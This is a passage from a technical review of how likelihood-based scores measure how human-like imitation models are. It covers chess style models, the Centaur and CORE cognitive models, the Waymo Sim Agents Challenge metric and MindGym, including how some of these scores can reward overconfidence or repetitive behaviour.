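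They also devised a measure of style. It takes the board before and after each move, compresses the pair to a point on a two-dimensional map, and counts how many points fall in each square of a 15-by-15 grid. The researchers then compare the player's distribution over squares, P, with the model's, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

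The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. As a check, the researchers compared each champion's training games with held-out games. The divergence was at most 0.069 when both sets came from the same champion and at least 0.101 when they came from different champions, so it can be used to distinguish these players.

| Model | Move accuracy | Average divergence from the champion |
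|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| With player embeddings | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With embeddings and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The champion's own held-out games | – | 0.046 |

Learning each player's style barely changed accuracy. For Bobby Fischer, accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points while the divergence got slightly worse. For José Raúl Capablanca, accuracy fell slightly while the divergence improved. Search brought the models closest to the champions by the new measure but made them much worse at predicting moves.

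There are good reasons to doubt that search captured the champions' styles. In Jacob and colleagues' experiments, a moderate amount of search slightly improved accuracy, so a fall of 19 points suggests that this search chose moves the champions would not have played. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may simply have smoothed the distribution. The models without search always played their most likely move, which probably made their play less varied than a person's.

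The measure also favours the models somewhat, because each model moved from positions that the champion had reached, and the position before the move counts towards the divergence. A model that played random legal moves from the same positions might also score well, but the study did not test one. Even the best average divergence, 0.101, is only as low as the divergence between the two most similar champions.

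The study reports accuracy rather than likelihood, but likelihood is better for detecting style because, as Carlson found with Matilda, style mostly shifts probability between reasonable moves. In Tang and colleagues' results, adapting Maia-2 to a player using 20 games lowered the log loss by about 0.052 nats per move. Over three games of 40 moves, the reduction totals about 6.2 nats, so the player's moves together are about 500 times as probable under the adapted model as under the original.

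A stricter test would score each player's held-out games with every player's model. If a player's own model doesn't score highest on their games, the gain may come from something all the players share, such as their strength or the openings of their era.

### Centaur's predictions and simulations

Centaur, the language model that Binz and colleagues trained on human choices, is the best-known attempt to imitate people across many tasks. Besides the original Llama, they compared it with 14 established psychological and statistical models, each made for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur predicted new participants better than these models in all but one experiment. It also did well on experiments that differed from its training data:

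| Log loss per response | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the three-option gambling task, the specialised model used parameters fitted to a similar task with two options. Its loss was 0.98, not far below the 1.10 from uniform guessing. Much of Centaur's advantage on this task therefore comes from the specialised model's poor generalisation from two options to three.

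Centaur also had an advantage with new participants. The specialised models had to use one set of parameters for everyone, although psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Centaur's input includes everything the participant has done so far in the session, so it can adapt to that person, like the model with memory at the fork. Part of its gain may therefore come from this adaptation rather than from a better account of how people choose.

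Binz and colleagues then had Centaur complete whole experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. In the horizon task, a participant makes either one or six free choices between two slot machines. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. Centaur also showed a similar tendency to try the machine with less information available.

The two-step task is more about individual differences. A participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then picks an alien that may hand over treasure. Some people repeat choices that were followed by treasure, while others work out which ship is likely to reach the better planet. Centaur's runs included both kinds of behaviour and mixtures of the two, as the human data did, whereas a model that reproduced only the average participant would not have shown this variation.

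Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reached a less favourable conclusion from three tasks. In one, the better of two options gives a reward 80% of the time, until the options swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted people's choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it made its own choices, it switched more slowly than Llama and in some runs never switched.

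The recorded choices in that test came from a simple learning program, not people, so slower switching alone doesn't prove that Centaur is unlike people. But people normally change their choice within several trials, so runs with no switch are hard to reconcile with human behaviour.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on human data from the horizon task. It predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it made its own choices, having more of them left didn't affect it as it affects people. This conflicts with the results of Binz and colleagues, who summarised behaviour by total points and fitted parameters, whereas Namazova and colleagues used the share of best choices on each trial. A model can earn a human-like total without exploring at the right moments, but that doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Binz and colleagues also reported human-like exploration.

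In the third task, which was new to Centaur, participants sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, that changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less accurately than a specialised model did. When it performed the task itself, it made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

Other researchers rate Centaur's simulations more highly. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes the data that such models generate as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from 50 experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers tested the theories on ten human experiments and report that such theories can generalise to people. This is compatible with the failures above, because a simulation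 can reproduce the pattern that one theory needs and still get other patterns wrong.

### Whether Centaur uses the task or a shortcut

A model could predict choices well without using the description of the experiment. People often repeat themselves or alternate, so earlier choices alone may help a lot in predicting the next one. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two 2025 studies of Centaur, one by Xie and Zhu and one by Liu and Ding, each covering four experiments. Both found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the instructions or left only the choice history.

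To test this more widely, Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101, Centaur's training data. They then removed different parts of the text from 27 experiments. In one condition, they kept the layout of each trial but replaced the stimuli and feedback with placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned, and their predictions became worse than chance.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that choice history is enough. But the 75.7% figure may exaggerate how much the models normally rely on the missing content. A model that merely lacked information could score at chance by giving every option equal probability, so a score below chance suggests that the unfamiliar placeholders also made its predictions worse.

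The findings on instructions are easier to explain, because a model can often work out the task without reading the rules if the text shows, for example, a participant choosing between two slot machines and seeing what each pays. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of trials in two experiments. Shuffling did not affect prediction where the trials were independent, but made it worse where each trial depended on earlier responses, as expected if the models use the structure of the task.

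Their results also show that models with similar scores on familiar experiments can differ greatly in how well they resemble people in new ones. On new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, eight models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had log losses within 0.028 nats of one another. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same models' losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033.

### The same choices by a different process

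Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, and this ambition has drawn more criticism than the model's predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and could in principle model data from any behaviour, including non-human behaviour. On this view, Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

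Da Pelo and colleagues make a similar argument in their LAPITHS framework and tried to support it by matching Centaur's likelihood with ordinary language models. On the two-step task, their five models had estimated log losses of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51. They argue that a good likelihood can't be a sign of human-like cognition if models with no special training on human choices predict people almost as well.

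The different ways of estimating the probabilities weaken the comparison, and so does the information available to the models. The five models had access to a file listing which aliens would hand over treasure on each trial, whereas a participant learns this only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information for two of the models, the losses rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 of a coin flip. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary models match Centaur when given only the information a participant has.

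The general argument doesn't depend on that experiment. Da Pelo and colleagues also compare Centaur's design with four features that theories of human learning propose for this task. By their count, Centaur has only the ability to keep information available until the outcome. It lacks human limits on memory, an explicit calculation of where each ship is likely to go, and a mechanism that updates its estimates after each reward.

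It is debatable whether Centaur learns from feedback, because its parameters stay fixed during an experiment but its predictions change as the record of rewards grows. The answer depends on how closely a model's mechanism has to match the theory.

Response times are one of two kinds of evidence beyond choices that Binz and colleagues offer. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is harder to predict, and the entropy of Centaur's predictions accounted for response times better than the entropy of Llama's or the specialised models' predictions. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this entropy is calculated from the same choice probabilities. A model that predicts choices better should therefore also predict response times better, whatever its internal process.

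The other evidence comes from brain scans, where Centaur's internal signals predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did. In response, Da Pelo and colleagues had language models write out activity levels for 14 brain regions, and two of the models produced patterns whose correlation with human ones averaged above 0.92. But the researchers acknowledge that the models may largely have copied an example pattern included in their instructions. This shows that a high correlation across regions can be easy to get, but it doesn't explain Centaur's result, which came from a different test.

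A model that predicts behaviour without explaining it can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied people choosing between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They began with a rule suggested by a language model, that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the best expert. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was favoured by a better expert.

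Replacing the simpler theory's strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered its Akaike information criterion from 181.7 to 71.7, about level with Centaur's 72.5. This criterion combines likelihood with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. Here, Centaur's high likelihood served as a target that showed how much the simpler theory was missing.

### Psych-201 and a simpler model

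*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and used log-likelihood to measure how closely a language model's behaviour resembles people's. By this measure, the further training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant consistently made models less human-like, though the average effects were small (0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations).

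Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell too. Centaur also had further training, but on human choices, and it predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did on tasks it had not trained on.

Psych-201 also allowed a test of resemblance to individuals. Researchers often give a language model a participant's age, nationality or questionnaire results, hoping it will behave like that person. Adding such details changed the likelihood by no more than 0.02 standard deviations, possibly because the models already had the participant's earlier responses as input, and these may be more useful than age for predicting the next one. The details might matter more for a participant's first response, or when a model has to simulate that person from the start.

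In October 2026, two of Centaur's creators took up several of the critics' concerns, though not point by point. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) call a good fit to choices necessary but not sufficient for a model of human cognition. Their new model, CORE, combines established ideas from psychology in a stack of memories that store prediction errors, with a forgetting rate that depends on the context.

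CORE predicted held-out choices in Psych-201 better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with a total log loss of 262,572 nats against Centaur's 389,151. Centaur's original training data covered fewer experiments, so unless Binz and Schulz retrained it, some of the studies were represented in CORE's training data but not in Centaur's.

They also simulated participants with CORE and checked 67 effects that the original studies reported in people. An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the reported direction, or if neither people nor CORE showed a significant effect. They repeated the test with parts of the model removed, so likelihood can be compared directly with behaviour in whole experiments. The log losses below for the reduced versions are calculated from the reported differences.

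| Version of CORE | Held-out log loss | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 262,572 | 50 of 67 |
| Without forgetting | 276,055 | 42 of 67 |
| With a single memory layer | 361,488 | 22 of 67 |

Of these three versions, those with better likelihood also produced more realistic simulations. But the single-layer version, which reproduced only a third of the effects, had a lower total log loss than Centaur. It reproduced simple preferences between options but lost most effects that require learning during the experiment. As with the T-shaped maze, an average over all choices can hide such a failure.

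The complete model reproduced all 11 effects about exploration but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgement, probably because it had learned only from transcripts of experiments. Six of the 17 effects it failed to reproduce were in the right direction but not statistically significant. Some of those effects are fragile in people too, since resampling the original participants reproduced them only 65% to 85% of the time.

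CORE offers more evidence about process than Centaur because researchers can inspect parts of it that have a psychological meaning. Its learning rates tended to fall as evidence accumulated, and its memories faded faster when a new game began, as theories of human learning and memory predict. These patterns make CORE a plausible account, but they don't show that people use the same mechanism.

### Which resemblance a gain supports

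A higher likelihood on held-out recordings is direct evidence that an imitator better predicts next actions for demonstrators and situations like those in the test. A higher likelihood also makes realistic episode statistics more likely when the models are versions of one design and the gain is large, as with CORE. But the fly results and Centaur's failures to switch show that researchers still need to run the model and compare whole episodes with recorded ones.

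A gain in log-likelihood is evidence that a model has captured a player's individual style only if the comparison isolates that player, for example by testing the player's model against models of similar players on the player's later games. The gain per decision may be tiny, so the total over many decisions is more informative.

Likelihood is more useful for finding faults in a theory of how people choose than for confirming it. A proposed process that predicts choices much worse than another model with the same information is missing something about how people choose. If it predicts them equally well, many other processes could still have produced the same behaviour, and researchers need other evidence to choose between them, such as how people respond when the experiment changes.

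## Likelihood scores computed from the model's own runs

Researchers can judge an imitator's own runs by training a network to tell them from real ones, as with the simulated flies, but this gives a detection rate, not a likelihood. Two projects compute a likelihood from the model's own runs. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest in simulating traffic, measures how probable a recorded drive is among the model's runs. MindGym, a set of psychology experiments for language-model agents, measures how probable the agent's actions are under a separate model of people. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

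### How the Waymo challenge scores a simulation

Companies test self-driving software in simulated traffic. Replaying recorded traffic works badly because the other cars don't react when the self-driving car departs from the recording. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) set up a contest for models that do react. Each scenario starts with 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic. The entrant's model then moves every car, cyclist and pedestrian (up to 128) for eight seconds. It updates their positions ten times a second, based on its own earlier output. The entrant submits 32 simulated futures for each scenario.

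The obvious score is the probability that the model gives to the recorded future. Calculated exactly, this would add nothing to scoring on recorded histories, because it is the same product of step-by-step probabilities. The organisers couldn't calculate it anyway, because they receive only samples, and no sample will match eight seconds of busy traffic exactly. They compare features of the traffic instead:

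1. For each road user, the evaluator measures nine features in all 32 futures. Seven have a value at every step: speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration, distance to the nearest object, time to collision and distance to the road's edge. The other two record whether the road user ever collided and whether it ever left the road.
2. The evaluator makes a histogram of each feature. For speed, this pools 32 × 80 = 2,560 values. A small amount added to each bin prevents zero probabilities.
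3. The evaluator looks up the probability of each recorded value in the histogram, averages the logarithms over time, and takes the exponential.
4. The results are averages over road users and scenarios, one for each feature.
5. The total is a weighted average of the nine results. In 2023, collisions and road departures each had twice the weight of any other feature.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SceneDiffuser*, write the third step as

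m = exp[(1/T) × Σ log h(fₜ)]

where fₜ is the recorded value at step t and h is the histogram's probability for it. Suppose a recorded car drives at a steady speed for six seconds and stands still for two. If the simulated car stands still half of the time, both bins have a probability of 0.5 and m is 0.50. If the entrant could replay the recording 32 times, the bins would have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and m would be 0.57.

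Even an exact replay of the recorded behaviour scores well below 1, because the histogram discards the order of events. Like an ordinary log-likelihood, the average logarithm inside the brackets equals minus the sum of two terms, the entropy of the recorded values and the KL divergence from the recorded values to the simulated ones. A replay reduces the divergence to zero but leaves the entropy unchanged.

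Montali and colleagues discarded timing so that a simulated driver could do the same things as the recorded one at slightly different moments. Waymo changed the scoring between the two years, so the scores below are comparable only within the same column.

| Model | 2023 scoring | 2024 scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Recording replayed 32 times | 0.722 | 0.819 |
| MVTE, the 2023 winner | 0.645 | 0.732 |
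| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 0.700 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 | 0.381 |
| Random positions | 0.155 | 0.144 |

MVTE was the only 2023 entry that benefited from training on its own runs. Its simulated road users were on average 3.9 m from their recorded positions, against 2.1 m for MTR+++, but MVTE scored higher. Average distance penalises any departure from the recording, even a realistic one, whereas the histograms reward varied futures. Waymo's Wayformer model scored 0.338 with its most likely future repeated 32 times and 0.421 with 32 different sampled futures.

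The challenge also detects failures that a score on recorded histories can't. Wayformer, trained only on recordings, scored 0.575 when simulated with its most likely predicted future and replanning twice a second, but 0.338 when replanning ten times a second. The network had the same likelihood on recorded histories in both cases, but using its own output more often made its errors compound faster.

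Jiang and colleagues saw the same effect in a diffusion model. It scored 0.730 when it planned all eight seconds at once, and 0.492 when it made a fresh plan ten times a second. Refining the previous plan at each step raised the score to 0.673. Planning everything at once is against the rules, because the simulated traffic then can't react to anything new.

### Cornelisse's tests of the Waymo score

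In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested whether a high score means human-like driving, as it ought to, by scoring behaviour whose quality was already known. On recordings chosen to contain no collisions or road departures, the human trajectories replayed 32 times scored 0.82 and a random policy scored 0.45. Random driving earned more than half of the highest practical score, so a total of 0.6 is less impressive than it looks. Waymo's own random agent scored far lower, partly because it placed every road user almost on top of the self-driving car, so all of them collided.

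In another test, Cornelisse used 5,000 randomly chosen scenarios without cleaning them. The policy again reproduced the human trajectories, but Cornelisse set every record of a collision or road departure to "none". The result, in effect a human driver who never collides or leaves the road, scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time.

Drivers probably did not make most of the missing mistakes. In the uncleaned data, 4.2% of the trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Ordinary driving isn't that dangerous, so nearly all of the collisions must be labelling errors, such as two cars whose estimated outlines overlap. Jiang and colleagues report lower but still implausible rates of 2.8% and 11.1% for the official test recordings.

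A labelling error can remove nearly all of a careful simulation's collision score for a road user. If the recording contains a false collision and none of the 32 futures has one, the 0.1 added to each bin leaves the recorded outcome with a probability of about 0.003. In the version Cornelisse tested, collisions and road departures each made up 25% of the total score, so errors at the rates above would lower it by about 0.05. The rest of the gap between 0.82 and 0.72 probably comes from the different scenarios, since Cornelisse cleaned the data for only one of the tests. The leaderboard position is also a rough guide, because the other entries ran on Waymo's test scenarios.

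The weighting causes problems even when the labels are correct. Cornelisse took the replayed human trajectories and marked a single collision in each of the 32 futures. The total fell from 0.82 to 0.57, a drop equal to the entire collision share. Marking a collision at every step of one future, and none in the other 31, barely changed the total. The score depends on how many futures contain a collision, regardless of how many collisions each contains or how serious they are.

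A score that ignores time also misses the order of events. In the earlier example, a car that stands still for two seconds and then drives for six gets the same 0.57 as one that drives first and stops later. If there is a red light at the end of the road, only the second is driving sensibly. Cornelisse proposes measures that take timing into account, and would treat collisions and road departures as a separate safety test.

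That separation makes sense for a policy that will drive a real car. The case for it is weaker in simulated traffic, since real drivers make mistakes and a self-driving car has to cope with them. Montali and colleagues noticed that several entrants had built in ways to avoid collisions, and warned that this could remove the rare bad drivers from the simulation.

The way the score is averaged encourages this. Each road user has only one recorded collision outcome, so the third step turns its log-probability back into a probability, and the evaluator then averages these probabilities. As at the fork, averaging probabilities favours overconfidence. Suppose 4% of road users in a given situation collide, and it is impossible to predict which ones. A simulation in which 4% collide has an expected collision score of 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.923, while one in which nobody ever collides has an expected score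 of about 0.96. If the evaluator averaged the logarithms instead, the accurate simulation would score higher, at −0.17 compared with −0.23 for the one without collisions.

Cornelisse's careful driver therefore scored lower than a replay copied from the recording. An entrant who can't tell which road users will collide does best by avoiding all collisions. But some labelling errors are predictable, such as two parked cars that already overlap at the start, and a model can raise its score by reproducing them.

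### A car that stops for no reason

The score can also be misleading when a recording omits the reason for an action. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded car that slows down, probably for something the recording vehicle couldn't see, and disappears from the recording after about four seconds. The imitation model CAT-K copied the slowing and stopped the car in the middle of an empty road. With the researchers' correction method, CRAFT, the car kept driving. The stopped car scored 0.612 and the moving car scored 0.510.

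CRAFT trains a second network to recognise unreasonable behaviour, such as collisions and unexplained stops, and uses it to make such actions less likely while the simulation runs. In Waymo's evaluation, CRAFT lowered CAT-K's collision rate from 4.7% to 3.9% and its rate of running red lights from 3.5% to 2.3%, but the overall score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the fact that the score rewards matching incomplete recordings.

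The lower score may reflect a real loss of human variety as well as faults in the recordings. In their figures, the 32 futures without CRAFT were on average 3.88 m from the recording and the closest was 1.99 m away, so they varied a lot. With CRAFT, the average was 3.55 m and the closest 3.34 m, so the futures had become nearly identical, which the Waymo score is designed to penalise.

### Scoring an agent with a model of people

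The Waymo score needs a recording that starts from the same situation as the simulation, but in a long psychology experiment, an agent's choices may soon lead to a history that no participant had. Cao and colleagues built MindGym to score agents in such cases too. It turns 25 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and bargaining games, into tasks in which the agent's choices affect what happens next.

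For each experiment, the researchers trained a recurrent network on people's choices. The networks predicted held-out participants' choices 37.6 percentage points more accurately than random guessing, averaged over the 23 tasks with distinct options. The researchers then held the networks fixed and used them to score agents. As an agent works through a task, the network receives the agent's own history and assigns a probability to each possible next action. The score is the average log probability of the actions the agent takes.

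MindGym scores an agent's actions by the probability that a model of people assigns to them. Usually the model being evaluated supplies the probabilities, as when Binz and colleagues scored Centaur on the probability it gave to people's actions. MindGym's evaluator never needs the agent's own probabilities, so it doesn't have to sum over wordings or reasoning traces.

But it also changes what the score rewards. Let π(a|s) be the agent's probability for action a and p(a|s) the judge's. The agent takes action a with probability π(a|s), so its expected score in that situation is Σ π(a|s) log p(a|s). Adding and subtracting log π(a|s) gives

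Σ π(a|s) log p(a|s) = Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) − Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/p(a|s)]

The first sum on the right is minus the agent's entropy, and the second is the KL divergence from the agent to the judge. The same holds for whole runs, where the environment's terms cancel as before, so per decision:

expected score = −(agent's entropy) − (KL divergence from agent to judge)

A likelihood score computed from the agent's own runs includes the agent's entropy, so an agent can raise its score just by becoming more predictable. In an ordinary log-likelihood, the entropy is the demonstrator's and is the same for every imitator.

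At the fork where people go left 70% of the time, an agent with exactly the same odds has zero KL divergence from them and an expected score of −0.611. Lowering the agent's temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises its score to −0.49, although it then goes left too often. If it always goes left, it scores −0.357, the highest possible. The score is therefore not proper as a test of whether an agent matches people.

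### Always answering "non-match"

In the N-back task, a participant sees a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the letter a given number of places earlier. Most letters don't match, and people usually say so. An agent that ignored the letters and always answered "non-match" scored −0.249, higher than the −0.458 scored by held-out participants who were doing the task.

With no memory of earlier letters, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came close to this strategy, answering "non-match" 96.3% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matches and on non-matches, was 49.7%, no better than chance. With a full record of the task, its balanced accuracy rose to 77.5%, but its likelihood score fell from −0.365 to −0.472.

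N-back isn't a special case. Cao and colleagues compared simple policies with people across 20 tasks:

| Policy | Score | KL divergence from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out people | −0.438 | about 0 |
| The judge's most probable action every time | −0.130 | 0.130 |
| The best single action, always repeated | −0.297 | 0.297 |
| Random choice | −1.151 | 0.302 |

Repeating one action scored at least as well as people in 17 of the 20 tasks. The KL divergence is a better measure of resemblance because it is near zero for people and about as large for the repeated action as for random choice. For a policy with no entropy, the divergence is the score with its sign changed, so being predictable does not by itself lower the divergence.

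To calculate the divergence, the researchers again needed the agent's own probabilities, which they could get only for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash.

### What memory changed

MindGym's main experiment compared agents without memory to agents with one of four kinds: the full history, the last six events, the six most relevant events, or summaries that start a new episode whenever something surprising happens. Across 23 tasks and three language models, memory raised the score by an average of 0.168 nats per decision. This increase does not necessarily mean that memory makes agents more human-like.

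The breakdown for DeepSeek and Qwen suggests otherwise. With three of the four kinds of memory, lower entropy accounted for 76% to 95% of the gain. With the fourth, the six most relevant events, it accounted for more than the whole gain, because the agents' KL divergence from the judge rose.

| DeepSeek's memory | Gain in score | Gain from lower entropy | Change in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
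| Full history | 0.228 | 0.174 | −0.054 |
| Last six events | 0.159 | 0.150 | −0.008 |
| Six most relevant events | 0.143 | 0.183 | +0.040 |
| Summaries | 0.207 | 0.192 | −0.014 |

None of the memory types changed divergence by a statistically significant amount, compared with no memory, after correction for multiple comparisons. The full history looks best, but estimating its divergence differently cut the improvement for DeepSeek from 0.054 to 0.024. There is stronger evidence that the choice of events matters. Both six-event memories use the same amount of text, and the agents' divergence was clearly lower with the most recent events than with the most relevant ones.

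Whole runs also showed that memory made agents repetitive. In one task, participants learn which doors in a castle lead to valuable resources. GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history scored higher than people did, but it chose the same first door as in the previous round 95.8% of the time. The judge network repeated its first door about half of the time when it played the game itself. Across nine tasks, agents without memory had 53% of their measured behavioural features within the judge's normal range, compared with 34% to 47% for agents with memory.

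A network that scores each choice using the agent's own history can make repetition look more human than it is. Some people choose the same option again and again, so after 20 identical choices, the network gives a high probability to the twenty-first. That prediction may be reasonable even if very few people would have made the first 20 choices. The probability of the full run includes those early choices, but they have little effect on the average score per choice when the run is long.

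The judges also have to extrapolate. They predict held-out participants well, which shows that they work on histories that people produce, but agents can produce different ones. In a task where each pump of a balloon earns a point unless the balloon bursts, people attempted about 37 pumps per balloon, while the agents averaged between 1.5 and 5.3. Cao and colleagues say that a more direct test would be to show people the agents' histories and record what those people choose next.

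### Replayed histories against own runs

The researchers also tested how much it matters that agents create their own histories. In four tasks, they generated a history with the judge network and made the agents follow it. At each step, the agent proposed an action, the judge scored it, and the task continued with the action already in the history. The agents' proposals differed from those actions 43% to 53% of the time, so their own runs would soon have diverged from the judge's history.

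Memory raised the score by 0.389 nats on replayed histories and by 0.265 in the agents' own runs. The difference of 0.124 has a 95% interval from −0.117 to 0.519, so the experiment doesn't show that replay exaggerates the benefit of memory in general. However, the best kind of memory differed between replayed histories and the agents' own runs in four of the eight combinations of task and language model. A developer choosing a memory design from replayed histories could therefore pick the wrong one.

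The experiment isolates the effect of the history while keeping the direction of the score the same. In both conditions the judge scored the agent's actions, and the histories came from a network rather than from real participants, so this isn't a comparison with the usual score on recordings.

Replay also helps explain why repetition scored so well. On the replayed histories, always repeating the best single action scored −1.28 on average, far below the −0.69 of actions sampled from the judge. Repetition scored −0.297 in the table of simple policies, though on a different set of tasks. A repeated action loses much of its advantage when the history doesn't show the agent repeating it. Choosing the action the judge rated most likely still scored better than sampling, at −0.43, because that advantage comes from low entropy and not from the history.

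### Two directions of KL divergence

Scoring recordings under an imitator and scoring the imitator's runs under a model of people lead to different KL divergences. The first leads to the divergence from demonstrator to imitator, which is an average over what the demonstrator does. It is large if the imitator gives little probability to something the demonstrator often does. The second leads to the divergence from imitator to demonstrator, which averages over the imitator's behaviour instead and is large if the imitator often does something the demonstrator would hardly ever do.

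Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left and right equally often and hit it once in 1,000 times. Imitator A has learned to pass only on the left. Imitator B passes on both sides but hits the obstacle one time in five.

| | Demonstrator | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the left | 49.95% | 99.8% | 40% |
| Passes on the right | 49.95% | 0.1% | 40% |
| Hits the obstacle | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
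| Log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions | −0.70 | −3.46 | −0.92 |
| KL divergence, demonstrator to imitator | 0 | 2.76 | 0.22 |
| Score of its own actions under the demonstrator's odds | −0.70 | −0.70 | −1.94 |
| KL divergence, imitator to demonstrator | 0 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

B is a much better imitator than A by ordinary log-likelihood. B's collisions lower its score only by taking probability away from the two safe routes, which amounts to a loss of 0.22 nats. A scores badly because half of the recorded drivers pass on the right, and A assigns that route a probability of only 0.1%.

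The ranking reverses when the evaluator scores the imitators' own actions instead. A gets the same score as the demonstrator, because it hits the obstacle no more often than people do and the two ways around it are equally common. Its score therefore doesn't show that it never learned to pass on the right. The KL divergence of 0.68 does show this, but it is only about ln 2, the value for an imitator that always takes one of two equally common routes. With ten equally common routes, an imitator that used only one would have a divergence of about 2.3 nats.

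The ordinary divergence is infinite if the imitator never does something the demonstrator does, and the reverse divergence is infinite if the imitator does something the demonstrator never does. Setting a minimum on the probabilities the judge assigns keeps the reverse divergence finite. With a minimum of 1%, B's penalty for each collision would be at most 4.6 nats.

The Waymo score mostly follows the ordinary direction, since it measures whether the simulated futures cover what was recorded. It therefore penalises B only mildly. If the recorded car passed safely, B's collision score would be about 0.8, compared with nearly 1 for a simulation without collisions. Only the extra weight on collisions makes the loss bigger. MindGym's score penalises B severely but doesn't distinguish A from a person.

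Which error matters more depends on what the imitator is used for. A company that tested its self-driving car only against copies of A would never find out how the car responds to someone passing on the right. If the imitator itself were driving, passengers would be much safer with A than with B, even though B has the better log-likelihood.
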